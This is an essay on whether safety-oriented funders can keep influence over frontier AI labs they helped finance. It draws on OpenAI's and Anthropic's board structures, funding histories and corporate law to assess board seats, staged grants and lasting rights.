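# Can a safety organisation steer a frontier AI team it helped fund once the team succeeds?

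## Who funds frontier teams and what steering them means

A frontier team is a company or lab that builds some of the most capable AI models. Two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, took early money from people who feared what such models might do. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and its first backers pledged $1 billion in donations. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $124 million that year in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who uses his wealth to reduce the risk that AI wipes out humanity. The round was far larger than the median for rounds at the same stage, which *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Gad Weiss, 2026) puts at $11 million.

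A mission-aligned funder is a donor, investor or parent body that gives money mainly to advance a public purpose. It pays when the team is small, but by the time the team is large and the funder wants a say, the original money may hardly matter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is about $180 million a day, more than Tallinn's entire 2021 round. The company had raised $141 billion by then. Its stock market listing in November and an accompanying private share sale raised about $117 billion more after costs, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Tallinn's round is less than a thousandth of the total raised.

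### Donor, minority investor, nonprofit parent

An outside donor gets no shares, so any say it wants has to be a separate term of the gift. For example, when Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaking organisation, gave OpenAI $30 million, Open Philanthropy's executive director joined OpenAI's board. A donor without such a term can do little except refuse to give again. Suing afterwards is risky. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with its chief executive Sam Altman, sued and lost, as Semafor noted in May 2026.

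A minority investor buys shares that carry less than half the votes, along with any extra rights in the purchase agreement. Tallinn was a minority investor in Anthropic. He turned down a board seat because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns on AI risk. He argued instead for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy whom he trusted to represent his worries.

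A nonprofit parent owns or controls the company. The main AI example is the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. The Foundation already has power over the company, but its directors may never decide differently from the company's because nearly all of them sit on both boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page published by critics in October 2026, two of the Foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the company's board.

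People who discuss "safety funders" often treat these positions as interchangeable, which leads to mistakes. A right to appoint the board lets its holder replace the people who run the company, but a large shareholding alone does not, even if it is worth billions of dollars.

### Boards, shares, nonprofits, PBCs and trusts

Most US startups incorporate in Delaware, and Anthropic did too, so Delaware law supplies the basic rules here.

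A board of directors manages a corporation or oversees the people who do. It sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, normally by majority vote. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. They owe nothing extra to the funder who nominated them. A safety funder's nominee who votes to delay a lucrative model must therefore be able to defend the delay as good for the company. This is rarely hard in practice, because under the business judgment rule Delaware courts do not second-guess a careful, good-faith decision by directors with no conflicting interest, even if it turns out badly. Weiss concludes that the fear of shareholders suing safety-minded directors is largely overstated, but the rule also protects directors who vote to release the model.

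Under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the certificate of incorporation says otherwise. The certificate is the legal document that fixes a company's purpose, share classes and voting rights. Stockholders use their votes mainly to elect and remove directors. The certificate can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause, under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions.

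Voting power can therefore be entirely separate from a financial stake, so the percentage of a company that a funder owns is a very poor guide to who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before listing its shares, describes ordinary Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, with none. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the founders set up, carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits.

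A funder's share of the ordinary votes also shrinks. Suppose a funder buys 20% of a startup, and in each of four later rounds the startup issues new shares amounting to a fifth of the enlarged total. The funder ends with about 8% without selling any shares. A board seat loses weight in a similar way, since the investor who leads each big round usually gets a seat, often because the board is enlarged. Weiss describes this shift of control from the founders to later investors as the standard startup pattern. An early safety funder who accepts standard terms loses influence along with the founders.

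A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not hand its surplus to the people who run it. It may own shares in a for-profit company, elect that company's directors and control it outright. The nonprofit's own directors must serve its charitable mission, and state attorneys general can step in if they do not. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring before indicating that they would not object. Delaware also bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation (one without shares, the usual form) from merging with a public benefit corporation, though it may own one.

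A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is fairly weak as law. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors meet it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. The intended beneficiaries cannot enforce the duty. Only stockholders can, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, $2 million was roughly 22,500 shares. A minority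 investor may well own enough shares to sue, but an outside donor owns none and so cannot, however large the gift was.

Some states allow purpose trusts, whose trustees serve a cause rather than particular people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one, and its special class of shares elects a majority of the board. The trust did not fund Anthropic. It is a mission guardian, meaning a person or body outside investors' control that holds power over a company for the sake of its mission. A funder might reasonably want such a body to have that power instead of holding it directly.

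### Steering is a changed decision

From here on, steering a team means getting it to make a decision it would not otherwise have made. Open Philanthropy set itself nearly the same test in 2017, when it planned to ask whether its partnership with OpenAI had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Most of what funders point to as influence does not meet this test.

Tallinn's record at Anthropic is the clearest example, partly because he has been frank about it. In an interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he said his aim as an investor was to "displace money that doesn't care". He had a stake and knew the people in charge. That spring the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in frontier development, but neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. Anthropic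 said it did not sign petitions as a matter of policy, and Tallinn concluded that "Plan A failed".

Three years later Anthropic held back the release of Mythos, its top model at the time, which was the kind of restraint Tallinn had wanted. In April 2026 the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu asked him whether he had played a part. Tallinn said he had not done so directly, because the board had grown, leaving each stakeholder with less say, and events moved too fast for someone who did not live nearby to follow. He later added that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. The delay was good news for him, but it is not evidence of steering by the definition above. The same is true of Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its chatbot Claude, for which he also gave the company credit.

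This gives access but not the power to steer. Advice is a little closer to steering, but it changes a decision only when the listener is persuaded. Anthropic describes its trust as both selecting directors and advising the company's leaders, and the trust can select directors against the leaders' wishes. A financial return is further from steering because it doesn't change what the company does. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the foundation's interests in the company stood at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it made about $41 million in grants that year. That much wealth could pay for a great deal of safety work elsewhere, and a funder may decide that this is the better use of a successful investment.

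Under this definition, the best steering may leave no trace. If executives drop a plan because they expect a veto, the funder has steered them without casting a vote. Tallinn's investment might have had a similar effect if it kept out a less scrupulous investor who would have pushed for a faster release, but nobody can check that. Good evidence therefore requires a known plan, a funder or guardian who acted against it, and a result that differed from the plan.

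A safety funder would care about six decisions above all. By default, they fall to different people:

| Decision | Who makes it, unless the company's documents provide otherwise |
|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Executives, under the board's oversight |
| Pausing a training run | Executives, under the board's oversight |
| Spending on safety | Executives, within any budget the board sets |
| Changing the mission in the certificate | The board, with a stockholder vote |
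| Selling the company | The board, usually with a stockholder vote |
| Replacing the chief executive | The board alone |

The usual legal tools work much better for the decisions in the bottom half of this table than for those in the top half. A vote or a veto works on a sale or a change of mission because those decisions require a formal vote. A release or a training run can go ahead without one, and an outside director may not hear of it until the work is nearly done. A company can partly fix this by giving a particular body authority over releases. OpenAI's board-level safety committee, for example, has the final say on whether new models are released, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported in Ukrainian when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee. Even then, the members depend on the company's own staff to tell them what a model can do. Weiss regards this information gap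 as a basic weakness of outside guardians, who may have the best motives on the board but understand the product least. His argument is general and draws on research on startups rather than a tally of AI decisions, but Tallinn's account of trying to keep up from a distance fits it well.

### Two ways of pulling ahead

People who say that a team has "pulled ahead" of its early funders usually conflate gaining a technical lead with gaining independent revenue.

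Once a team has independent revenue, its funder's threat to withhold money is weaker. A technical lead reduces the funder's influence further. The funder's advisers now understand the team's models far less well than the team does, so their advice carries less weight, and the funder cannot credibly threaten to back an equally good team instead. The lead also attracts other investors, who may ask for less say over safety.

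Technical leadership and financial independence need not arrive together. In 2019 OpenAI was among the technical leaders but could not fund itself. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, created a for-profit arm to raise them, and soon took on Microsoft as its main investor. OpenAI's need for outside money was growing, but a donor giving $10 million a year mattered less than before because the company now needed billions. Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 was closer to the reverse case. Mowshowitz judged that its models had compared poorly with its rivals' for a time, but its revenue still rose 45% in three months.

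Revenue doesn't make a team independent of everybody either. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares around the listing and was still offering $10 billion of conditional financing afterwards, while Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of shares and also offers it credit. A supplier that can slow the next training run has influence that an early safety funder has probably lost, but it has no particular reason to use that influence for safety.

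Neither change cancels a vote or veto already in the certificate, but both make it harder to use. Weiss argues that even guardians with full formal control may give way to investors or suppliers if the company would otherwise fail. A funder is much harder to refuse when it has both a legal right and money the team still needs, so it matters how long that need will last.

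## Estimating how long the team will need the funder's money

How long a team needs a particular funder depends mostly on how fast its budget grows and who else would fund it. A funder can roughly estimate both before signing anything. The pattern long predates AI, and the best-known account of it comes from studies of foreign-owned mines and oil fields.

### Why power moves once the money is spent

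In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between a multinational company and the government of a country where it invests. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) set out the steps in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A mining company that has not yet built a mine can go elsewhere, so the government has to offer it generous terms. Once the company has paid for a mine, it cannot move it. Local firms learn the business, and the company's profits start to look too large for what it still contributes. The government then raises taxes or seizes the mine.

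A donor to an AI lab is like the mining company, and the lab is like the government. The donor is arguably worse off, because the lab has spent the donation on salaries and computing time, which nobody can repossess.

Allies help an investor protect its stake. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the US company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country, and it got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another US company, had no allies in Chile and got nothing.

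Outside natural resources, the evidence for Vernon's pattern is much weaker. Eden and colleagues report that in most later case studies the companies kept their bargaining power, often because they continued to supply something the country could not make for itself. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, concluded that investors lose bargaining power very slowly in industries with changing technology, and may even gain it. In AI, this exception fits a supplier of chips or data centres better than a grantmaker, because a grantmaker's second grant provides the same thing as its first.

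Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik generalised the point in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. They argue that an organisation depends on an outsider to the extent that it needs what the outsider supplies, the outsider can decide who gets it, and few others could supply it. The last condition is the hardest for a funder to meet, because money is the easiest resource to replace. A donor who covers a fifth of the budget has little power if other donors would fill the gap within a month, but one who covers a twentieth may have a good deal if the team needs that money to make next week's payroll.

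Venture capitalists deal with this through staged financing, in which they pay for a year or so of work and then decide whether to pay for more. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors checked on firms more often in industries with heavy research spending and few tangible assets, where outsiders find it hardest to judge the work. A frontier AI team is an extreme case of such a firm.

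*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) has the most detailed evidence on what investors write into their contracts. It covers 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies, nearly all from the 1990s. Control usually depended on results. Investors held a voting majority in 53% of the rounds if the founders met every target and in 69% if they missed them. In one contract, the investors gained voting control if earnings fell below an agreed figure.

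Investors lost power, however, when a company did very well. In 95% of the rounds, their special shares automatically turned into ordinary ones if the company listed on a stock market at a high enough price, typically three times what they had paid. They kept their share of the profits but lost their extra votes, board rights and other protections. That suits a venture capitalist, who has tripled the money and wants to sell. But a safety funder's worries grow as the company succeeds, so under the standard contract it would lose its special rights at about the time it most wants to use them.

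Kaplan and Stromberg also found that investors gained control by investing again. The share of companies in which investors had an assured voting majority rose by an average of 19 percentage points from one round to the next. The sample is old and drawn from firms the researchers already knew, so the exact percentages may not carry over to AI. But the direction of the change fits resource dependence theory, which would predict that control goes to those who are still paying.

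### What $10 million a year bought at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, or $10 million a year. The table compares that $10 million with OpenAI's spending in its first years, taken from the tax filings on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, and with a recent figure for its revenue, taken from Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The grant began in 2017, so the first row is hypothetical.

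| Year | OpenAI's budget | Share that $10 million covers | Time that $10 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million spent | 89% | 11 months |
| 2017 | $28.7 million spent | 35% | 4 months |
| 2018 | $51.5 million spent | 19% | 10 weeks |
| 2026 | $50 billion annualised revenue | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes |

The funder lost most of its practical leverage early. The grant's share of OpenAI's spending nearly halved between 2017 and 2018, before OpenAI had a commercial product or a large investor. A fixed grant's share halves whenever the budget doubles, which takes ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years if the budget grows at an annual rate *g*. OpenAI's spending grew by 80% in 2018. At that rate, the share halves every 14 months and falls from 19% to 5% in a little over two years.

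The last row compares the grant with revenue because OpenAI no longer publishes its spending in the same form. The grant would be an even smaller share of spending. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in OpenAI's latest reported quarter. Adding that loss to revenue gives costs of roughly $25 billion a quarter, so $10 million would last less than an hour.

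Anyone repeating this estimate would need to check which legal entity a filing covers. OpenAI's nonprofit reported spending $1.4 million in 2021, which would make the grant look seven times as large as the whole budget. By then the for-profit arm was doing the research, and its costs are not in that figure.

Funding dependence is how badly a team would be hurt if one funder withheld its money. That funder's share of the budget gives a first estimate, but the team's savings also matter. Suppose a team spends $50 million a year, has $10 million in the bank and gets $10 million a year from one donor, with other income covering the rest. If the donor leaves, the savings fill the gap for twelve months. The donor's threat to leave is serious only if the team could not find a replacement in that time. A funder should therefore ask to see the bank balance as well as the budget, and ask who turned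 down the last fundraising round and why.

### Informal control

Weiss argues that people who study AI governance focus too much on formal rights such as board seats and vetoes. Investors can also threaten to stop funding a startup, and the threat gets stronger as the startup runs down its cash. If an existing investor refuses to put in more money, new investors may be alarmed because they assume it knows of a problem. Large technology companies can withhold computing power as well as money. Founders also have leverage, because their knowledge and reputation may be most of what the investors bought. A founder who threatens to leave can do as much damage as an investor who refuses to pay.

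He illustrates the argument with a startup controlled by an ideal mission guardian, who wants only what is best for society. The startup has a product ready, and adding a safety feature would make it 10 points more valuable to society but less profitable. The sole investor, who cares only about profit, threatens to shut the startup down unless it releases the product immediately. A shutdown is worth zero.

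| Value to society without / with the feature | Guardian's choice if left alone | Guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 / −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 / 5 | Release with the feature (5) | No release (0) | 5 |
| 5 / 15 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without it (5) | 10 |

In the bottom row, the most important one, the guardian has full legal control and perfect motives but still releases the less safe product, because a flawed product that does some good is better than none. Weiss argues that an honest guardian with little bargaining power can rationally give in.

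His numbers imply, though he does not say so, that funders who back a lab because they think the world is better with it than without it are badly placed to threaten its survival. If a safety funder controlled the money instead, it could threaten to close the startup unless the team added the feature. In the bottom row, carrying out the threat would destroy something it values at 5, so the team has good reason to think the funder is bluffing. The threat is believable only in the middle row, where the funder would prefer no product to one without the feature. The profit-seeking investor in Weiss's example does not have this problem, because it does not mind what society loses.

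The example also assumes that no other investor would step in. This may hold for a startup with one backer and no cash, but it becomes less plausible as the team gains revenue and other investors compete for its shares. The argument is theoretical, so it is worth checking against the experience of people who tried to use their money this way.

### Elon Musk stops paying

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, according to *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the Daily Journal's report on the trial of his lawsuit against the company. If all of it arrived by the end of 2018, it was about 39% of the $96.9 million in contributions OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2018. He also co-founded OpenAI and sat on its board, so few safety funders will ever have a stronger position.

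Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the jury that Musk had demanded control of the organisation. They said that when his co-founders refused, he stopped funding it, tried to merge it into his car company, Tesla, and eventually abandoned it. Musk testified that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it. The jury did not choose between these accounts, because it found that he had sued too late.

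The two versions differ on Musk's motives, but in both he wanted terms that the team would not give, even though he was one of OpenAI's largest donors. By OpenAI's account at the trial, his direct donations stopped in 2017. He resigned as a director in February 2018, and the team set up its for-profit arm without him in 2019. Musk's lawyer confronted Brockman with an entry from Brockman's journal, written in the early years, which said that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. So Brockman had at least considered what the team might owe Musk, but Musk had no legal way to enforce any such obligation.

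OpenAI's finances suggest that losing his money could have been serious. According to ProPublica, OpenAI ended 2017 with net assets of $7.1 million, about three months of spending at that year's rate. But OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, mentions a $20 million pledge that an unnamed donor made in 2017 and paid in 2018. Counting the pledge, the team had closer to eleven months of spending. That was tight for an organisation whose costs were about to rise by 80%, but it was long enough to look for other money.

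If the $20 million is counted in 2017, when it was promised, contributions to OpenAI fell from $53.2 million that year to $29.9 million in 2018. The filings instead show a rise from $33.2 million to $49.9 million because they count the $20 million in 2018. Musk's withholding of money probably hurt OpenAI, or at least coincided with a lean year for new gifts, but it didn't give him control. It may also have made the for-profit arm more attractive to the people who remained after he left, since they needed investors more than before, though nobody has shown that it did.

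The case is an imperfect guide for a safety funder, because Musk asked for control of the whole organisation. A team might well have accepted a smaller demand, such as a veto over changes to its mission, from someone paying more than a third of its bills. Musk had the best chance of getting such a right before he gave the money.

### Microsoft and the money that replaced donations

Microsoft had a much stronger position at OpenAI than any donor did, because it supplied both money and the computing power needed to train models. Weiss reports that critics thought this gave Microsoft significant leverage over OpenAI's management, if not actual control. A team can replace a funder's money more easily than its computing power, since it cannot quickly move a large training run if no other suitable data centre has been built.

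Part of the evidence comes from the 2023 crisis, when Microsoft's offer to hire Altman added to the pressure on the board that had dismissed him. The rest is Musk's more contested allegation that Microsoft's $10 billion investment that year made OpenAI remove the caps on its investors' profits. If true, this would be a clear case of money changing a structure that was meant to protect the mission. The jury found that he had brought this claim too late as well, so it remains unproven.

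Microsoft's leverage has also changed. In October 2025 the two companies announced a revised agreement under which OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. This partly fits the pattern Vernon described, since OpenAI had become attractive enough to other suppliers that its early backer lost a privilege. But the order gives Microsoft another source of leverage, because a customer with a contract that large has to stay on good terms with its supplier.

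Cloud companies also sell AI models to their own customers, which gives them some control over AI developers' revenue. Mills explains that OpenAI's $50 billion revenue figure leaves out its partners' cut of certain sales, whereas Anthropic counts such sales in full and lists the cut as an expense. OpenAI had earlier given investors a figure of $70 billion, calculated using Anthropic's method. The difference implies that partners were keeping about $20 billion a year of what customers paid for OpenAI's products. A partner that controls access to those customers could hurt OpenAI without withdrawing any investment.

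### Dependence passes to larger funders

OpenAI needs far more outside money now than it did in 2018. It lost $13.5 billion in a quarter, so it cannot ignore its investors. Landymore, citing reports in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, writes that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. The company was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering its target.

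But OpenAI now has to listen to different people. In 2018, $10 million covered 19% of its spending. To match 19% of its revenue today, a funder would have to give about $9.7 billion a year. Sovereign funds, technology companies and the stock market can provide sums like that. SoftBank, for example, tied part of its investment to OpenAI's restructuring. No safety organisation that relies on donations can do the same. The OpenAI Foundation has the wealth on paper, but most of it is a stake in the company it is supposed to oversee.

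A small funder may have a little more influence than its share suggests when a round is in trouble, because the last investor to commit can decide whether the round closes. Even then, $100 million would be half a percent of a $20 billion round. Finding allies, as Kennecott did in Chile, is more promising. A large investor that fears lawsuits or regulation might insist on a safety condition that the small funder drafted, but it would do so for its own reasons and might trade the condition away for a better price.

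### Paying in stages, or securing rights first

A funder that expects the team to need its money for several years can pay in stages, but this works only if the funder can withhold later payments. OpenAI recorded the $20 million pledge of 2017 in its accounts as an unconditional promise, so the delay before payment gave the donor no obvious leverage. A staged grant needs written conditions and someone with the authority to decide whether the team has met them.

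Venture capitalists rarely rely on staged funding alone. Kaplan and Stromberg found that in almost 15% of rounds, investors released only part of the promised money at the start. In first rounds of this kind, an average of about half the money was conditional, and the investors were also significantly more likely to control the votes and the board. Kaplan and Stromberg suggest that some conditions are so hard to verify that investors accept them only when they have the power to judge the result themselves. "Adequate safety testing" would be such a condition.

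Staged payments also need to grow with the team's budget. Suppose a team spends $50 million in its first year and increases its spending by 80% a year. Three annual payments of $10 million would cover 20% of the budget, then 11%, then 6%, so threatening to withhold the last payment would give the funder the least leverage, even though that payment costs as much as the first. To keep covering 20%, the funder would have to pay $10 million, $18 million and $32 million, which is about $60 million in total instead of $30 million. A funder that cannot afford this should expect to lose most of its leverage by the third year.

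The funder can instead obtain lasting rights before the first payment, while the team still has few other offers. A right in a legal document does not shrink as the team's budget grows. Later investors may still try to remove it. In about 30% of the follow-on rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg examined, the new contract changed some right from an earlier one. The funder therefore needs a term that prevents any change to its rights without its consent and exempts them from the automatic conversion that normally comes with a stock market listing.

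In a summary of his argument written for ECGI, a European corporate governance institute, Weiss warns that unusual rights can put off investors and staff, particularly at startups without the fame and talent of OpenAI or Anthropic. The teams best able to attract them despite such terms also have the most other sources of money, so a funder has to ask for these rights very early, probably before anyone can be sure that the team will reach the frontier.

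Most safety organisations should prioritise the second option. Their money will be a large part of a frontier team's budget for perhaps two or three years, while the decisions they care about may come a decade later. They can still pay in stages during those years and use the later payments to ensure the team writes the promised rights into its legal documents.

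## Negotiating board seats and oversight panels

Startups routinely give large early investors a board seat, so a seat is one of the easier lasting rights for a safety funder to obtain. The funder's director can vote on whatever reaches the board and read the papers that directors receive. The director can also learn of a plan while there is still time to change it, which may matter more than the vote because releasing a model seldom needs a board vote.

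Directors owe their duties to the organisation, so the funder does not control its nominee's vote. A nominee who concludes that the funder is wrong about what the organisation needs must vote against the funder. Directors must also keep the board's business confidential, so a funder cannot assume that its nominee may report back what they hear. The agreement should state what the nominee may share and with whom.

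Executives also control much of what directors learn. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2021, testified in May 2026 that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). A funder that wants early warning should therefore ask for a written duty to inform directors of particular events, such as a new model's release or a training run above an agreed size, at least 30 days ahead.

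Some funders may prefer an observer, who attends meetings and reads board papers but has no vote and generally owes the AI developer only what the contract requires. That arrangement might have suited Tallinn, who did not take a seat at Anthropic himself but wanted someone he trusted on its board. But boards usually keep the right to exclude observers from sensitive discussions, which are the ones a safety funder would most want to hear.

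### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $30 million in general support over three years and a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. When it announced the grant in March 2017, Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

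Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a few leading labs would have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation working only on risk. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London lab, looked like the two best candidates. Open Philanthropy doubted that anyone could plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship with one of these labs to paying for a particular research project. It also hoped that a leading lab's involvement would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of the people doing it.

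Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), for analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. Weekly visits probably gave him a better view of the lab than formal board meetings would have.

Open Philanthropy was often reluctant to provide too much of any organisation's funding, and it was comfortable with this grant partly because OpenAI had other donors. This policy is reasonable for a charity, but it weakens the funder's bargaining position.

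The announcement also disclosed unusually close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may well have helped Karnofsky learn what was happening inside the lab, but they also meant that two of Open Philanthropy's advisers on AI worked for the organisation it was funding. Karnofsky eventually lost his seat because of one of these ties.

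In 2021 the Amodeis helped found Anthropic. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* recounts that Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, resigned from OpenAI's board that autumn and cited a potential conflict of interest. OpenAI seems to have made no announcement at the time, but it took his name off its website in October or November.

OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment on 8 September. According to Wikipedia's *Helen Toner*, she had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky had invited her to replace him. When appointed, she was director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy had helped establish with a $55 million grant.

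It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy had any right to choose Toner. Loeber thought the seat appeared permanent and inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to fill it. A reader commented under his article that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could suggest Toner but not insist on her, and she could not pass the seat on. The reader's version seems more likely, because Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant had secured a seat "for a few years", and Open Philanthropy's announcement contains no rule about a successor. Karnofsky stayed about 18 months beyond the three years, presumably because the other directors were happy to keep him. Toner left after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, and Open Philanthropy had no seat to fill.

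### One vote in nine

OpenAI's tax filings, which Loeber collected, list six directors at the end of 2017. By May 2021 the board had grown to nine, which reduced Karnofsky's single vote from 17% of the total to 11%.

Three of the nine directors worked for OpenAI. They were Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. A majority was five votes, so if the three employees voted together, they needed two of the six outside directors to win. Karnofsky, one of those six, needed four of the other five to defeat them.

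One rough measure of a seat's value is how often its vote would decide the result. Suppose each of the other eight directors is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. They split four to four in 70 of the 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of votes, so the ninth vote decides the result about 27% of the time. The table also shows what happens if the three employees always vote together, and if the funder has two nominees who do the same.

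| Funder's votes on a board of nine | Chance of deciding the result if the others vote independently | Chance if the three employees vote together |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 16% |
| Two | 55% | 31% |

If directors voted by coin toss, a second seat would roughly double the organisation's chance of changing a result. This suggests that a second seat is worth asking for, although real directors don't vote at random and often settle matters by discussion before a vote.

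A pair of allied directors can also attract criticism. The day after Altman's removal, Loeber objected that Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, both sat on the advisory board of GovAI, a research centre that he described as mostly funded by Open Philanthropy. He thought this made their votes too predictable for a board that had shrunk to six. Three directors had left earlier that year and nobody had replaced them, which lowered the majority needed to remove Altman from five votes to four, the number that removed him.

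Musk had wanted more than one vote. *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, from Bloomberg Government, reports that OpenAI's founders discussed a for-profit subsidiary with a 12-member board in 2017. Musk would have appointed four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each. After those talks failed, he asked for two more seats on the nonprofit's board, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*. If OpenAI had added those seats to the six the board had at the end of that year, he would have controlled three of eight votes and needed two allies for a majority. Karnofsky needed three allies when the board had six members and four when it had nine.

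### What the grant bought

Defenders of the grant argue that it secured attention for safety while OpenAI was still working out what kind of organisation to be. One person on the funder's side, who had reread the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, wrote in an online discussion that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. This person was sure that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, and thought that it would probably have created its for-profit arm sooner or that its other donors might have given more.

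Critics reply that Open Philanthropy gave money and credibility to a lab that was speeding up the technology the funder feared. Extra money pays for more experiments, which raise the chance of an impressive result that attracts an investor like Microsoft. Some people worry more about the implied endorsement, which may have encouraged safety-minded researchers to work at OpenAI. One commenter who approved of the grant still guessed that such researchers had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but did not think most of them were there because of the grant.

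Critics also say Open Philanthropy put too little effort into keeping the seat. That is a fair criticism of the original terms, but by 2021 Karnofsky had an obvious conflict of interest, the three years were over, and Open Philanthropy probably had no terms it could enforce.

Defenders of the grant say Altman would have been pleased to have Open Philanthropy on board but was relaxed about a refusal. If so, the board seat was closer to a courtesy than a concession, and OpenAI had little reason to promise that it would last, which somewhat weakens the defenders' account of the influence the grant brought. But $10 million was about a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017, so the money very likely affected the pace of its work unless another donor was ready to step in.

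There is very little public evidence that Karnofsky's board seat influenced OpenAI. Nobody involved seems to have named a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without him. One commenter remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, but how he voted is not public. Nobody has shown a connection between his time on the board and OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment, which some defenders cite but which OpenAI made nearly two years after he left.

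On this evidence, the grant bought access, but whether it also steered OpenAI is unknown. Open Philanthropy had planned to review the partnership every year. A funder planning similar reviews should secure the right to publish their findings, with commercial secrets removed, before its nominee signs a confidentiality agreement.

### Terms to settle before the first payment

A funder's right to a board seat should last for as long as the developer, or any successor, builds frontier models. If the right ends with the payments, it will expire at about the time the developer stops needing the money. The seat should also be on the board at the top of the corporate structure. Karnofsky's seat remained important after OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 because he sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled it.

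The right to choose a successor matters at least as much as the choice of the first director. Four of the nine people on OpenAI's board in May 2021 had left by July 2023. Karnofsky and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman cited conflicts of interest, Will Hurd left to run for president, and Shivon Zilis gave no public reason. A funder should expect its nominee to leave sooner than planned, so the right to fill the seat must belong to the funder, not to a named person. If the funder might close or lose interest, it can give that right to an independent body, such as the trust that fills seats on Anthropic's board.

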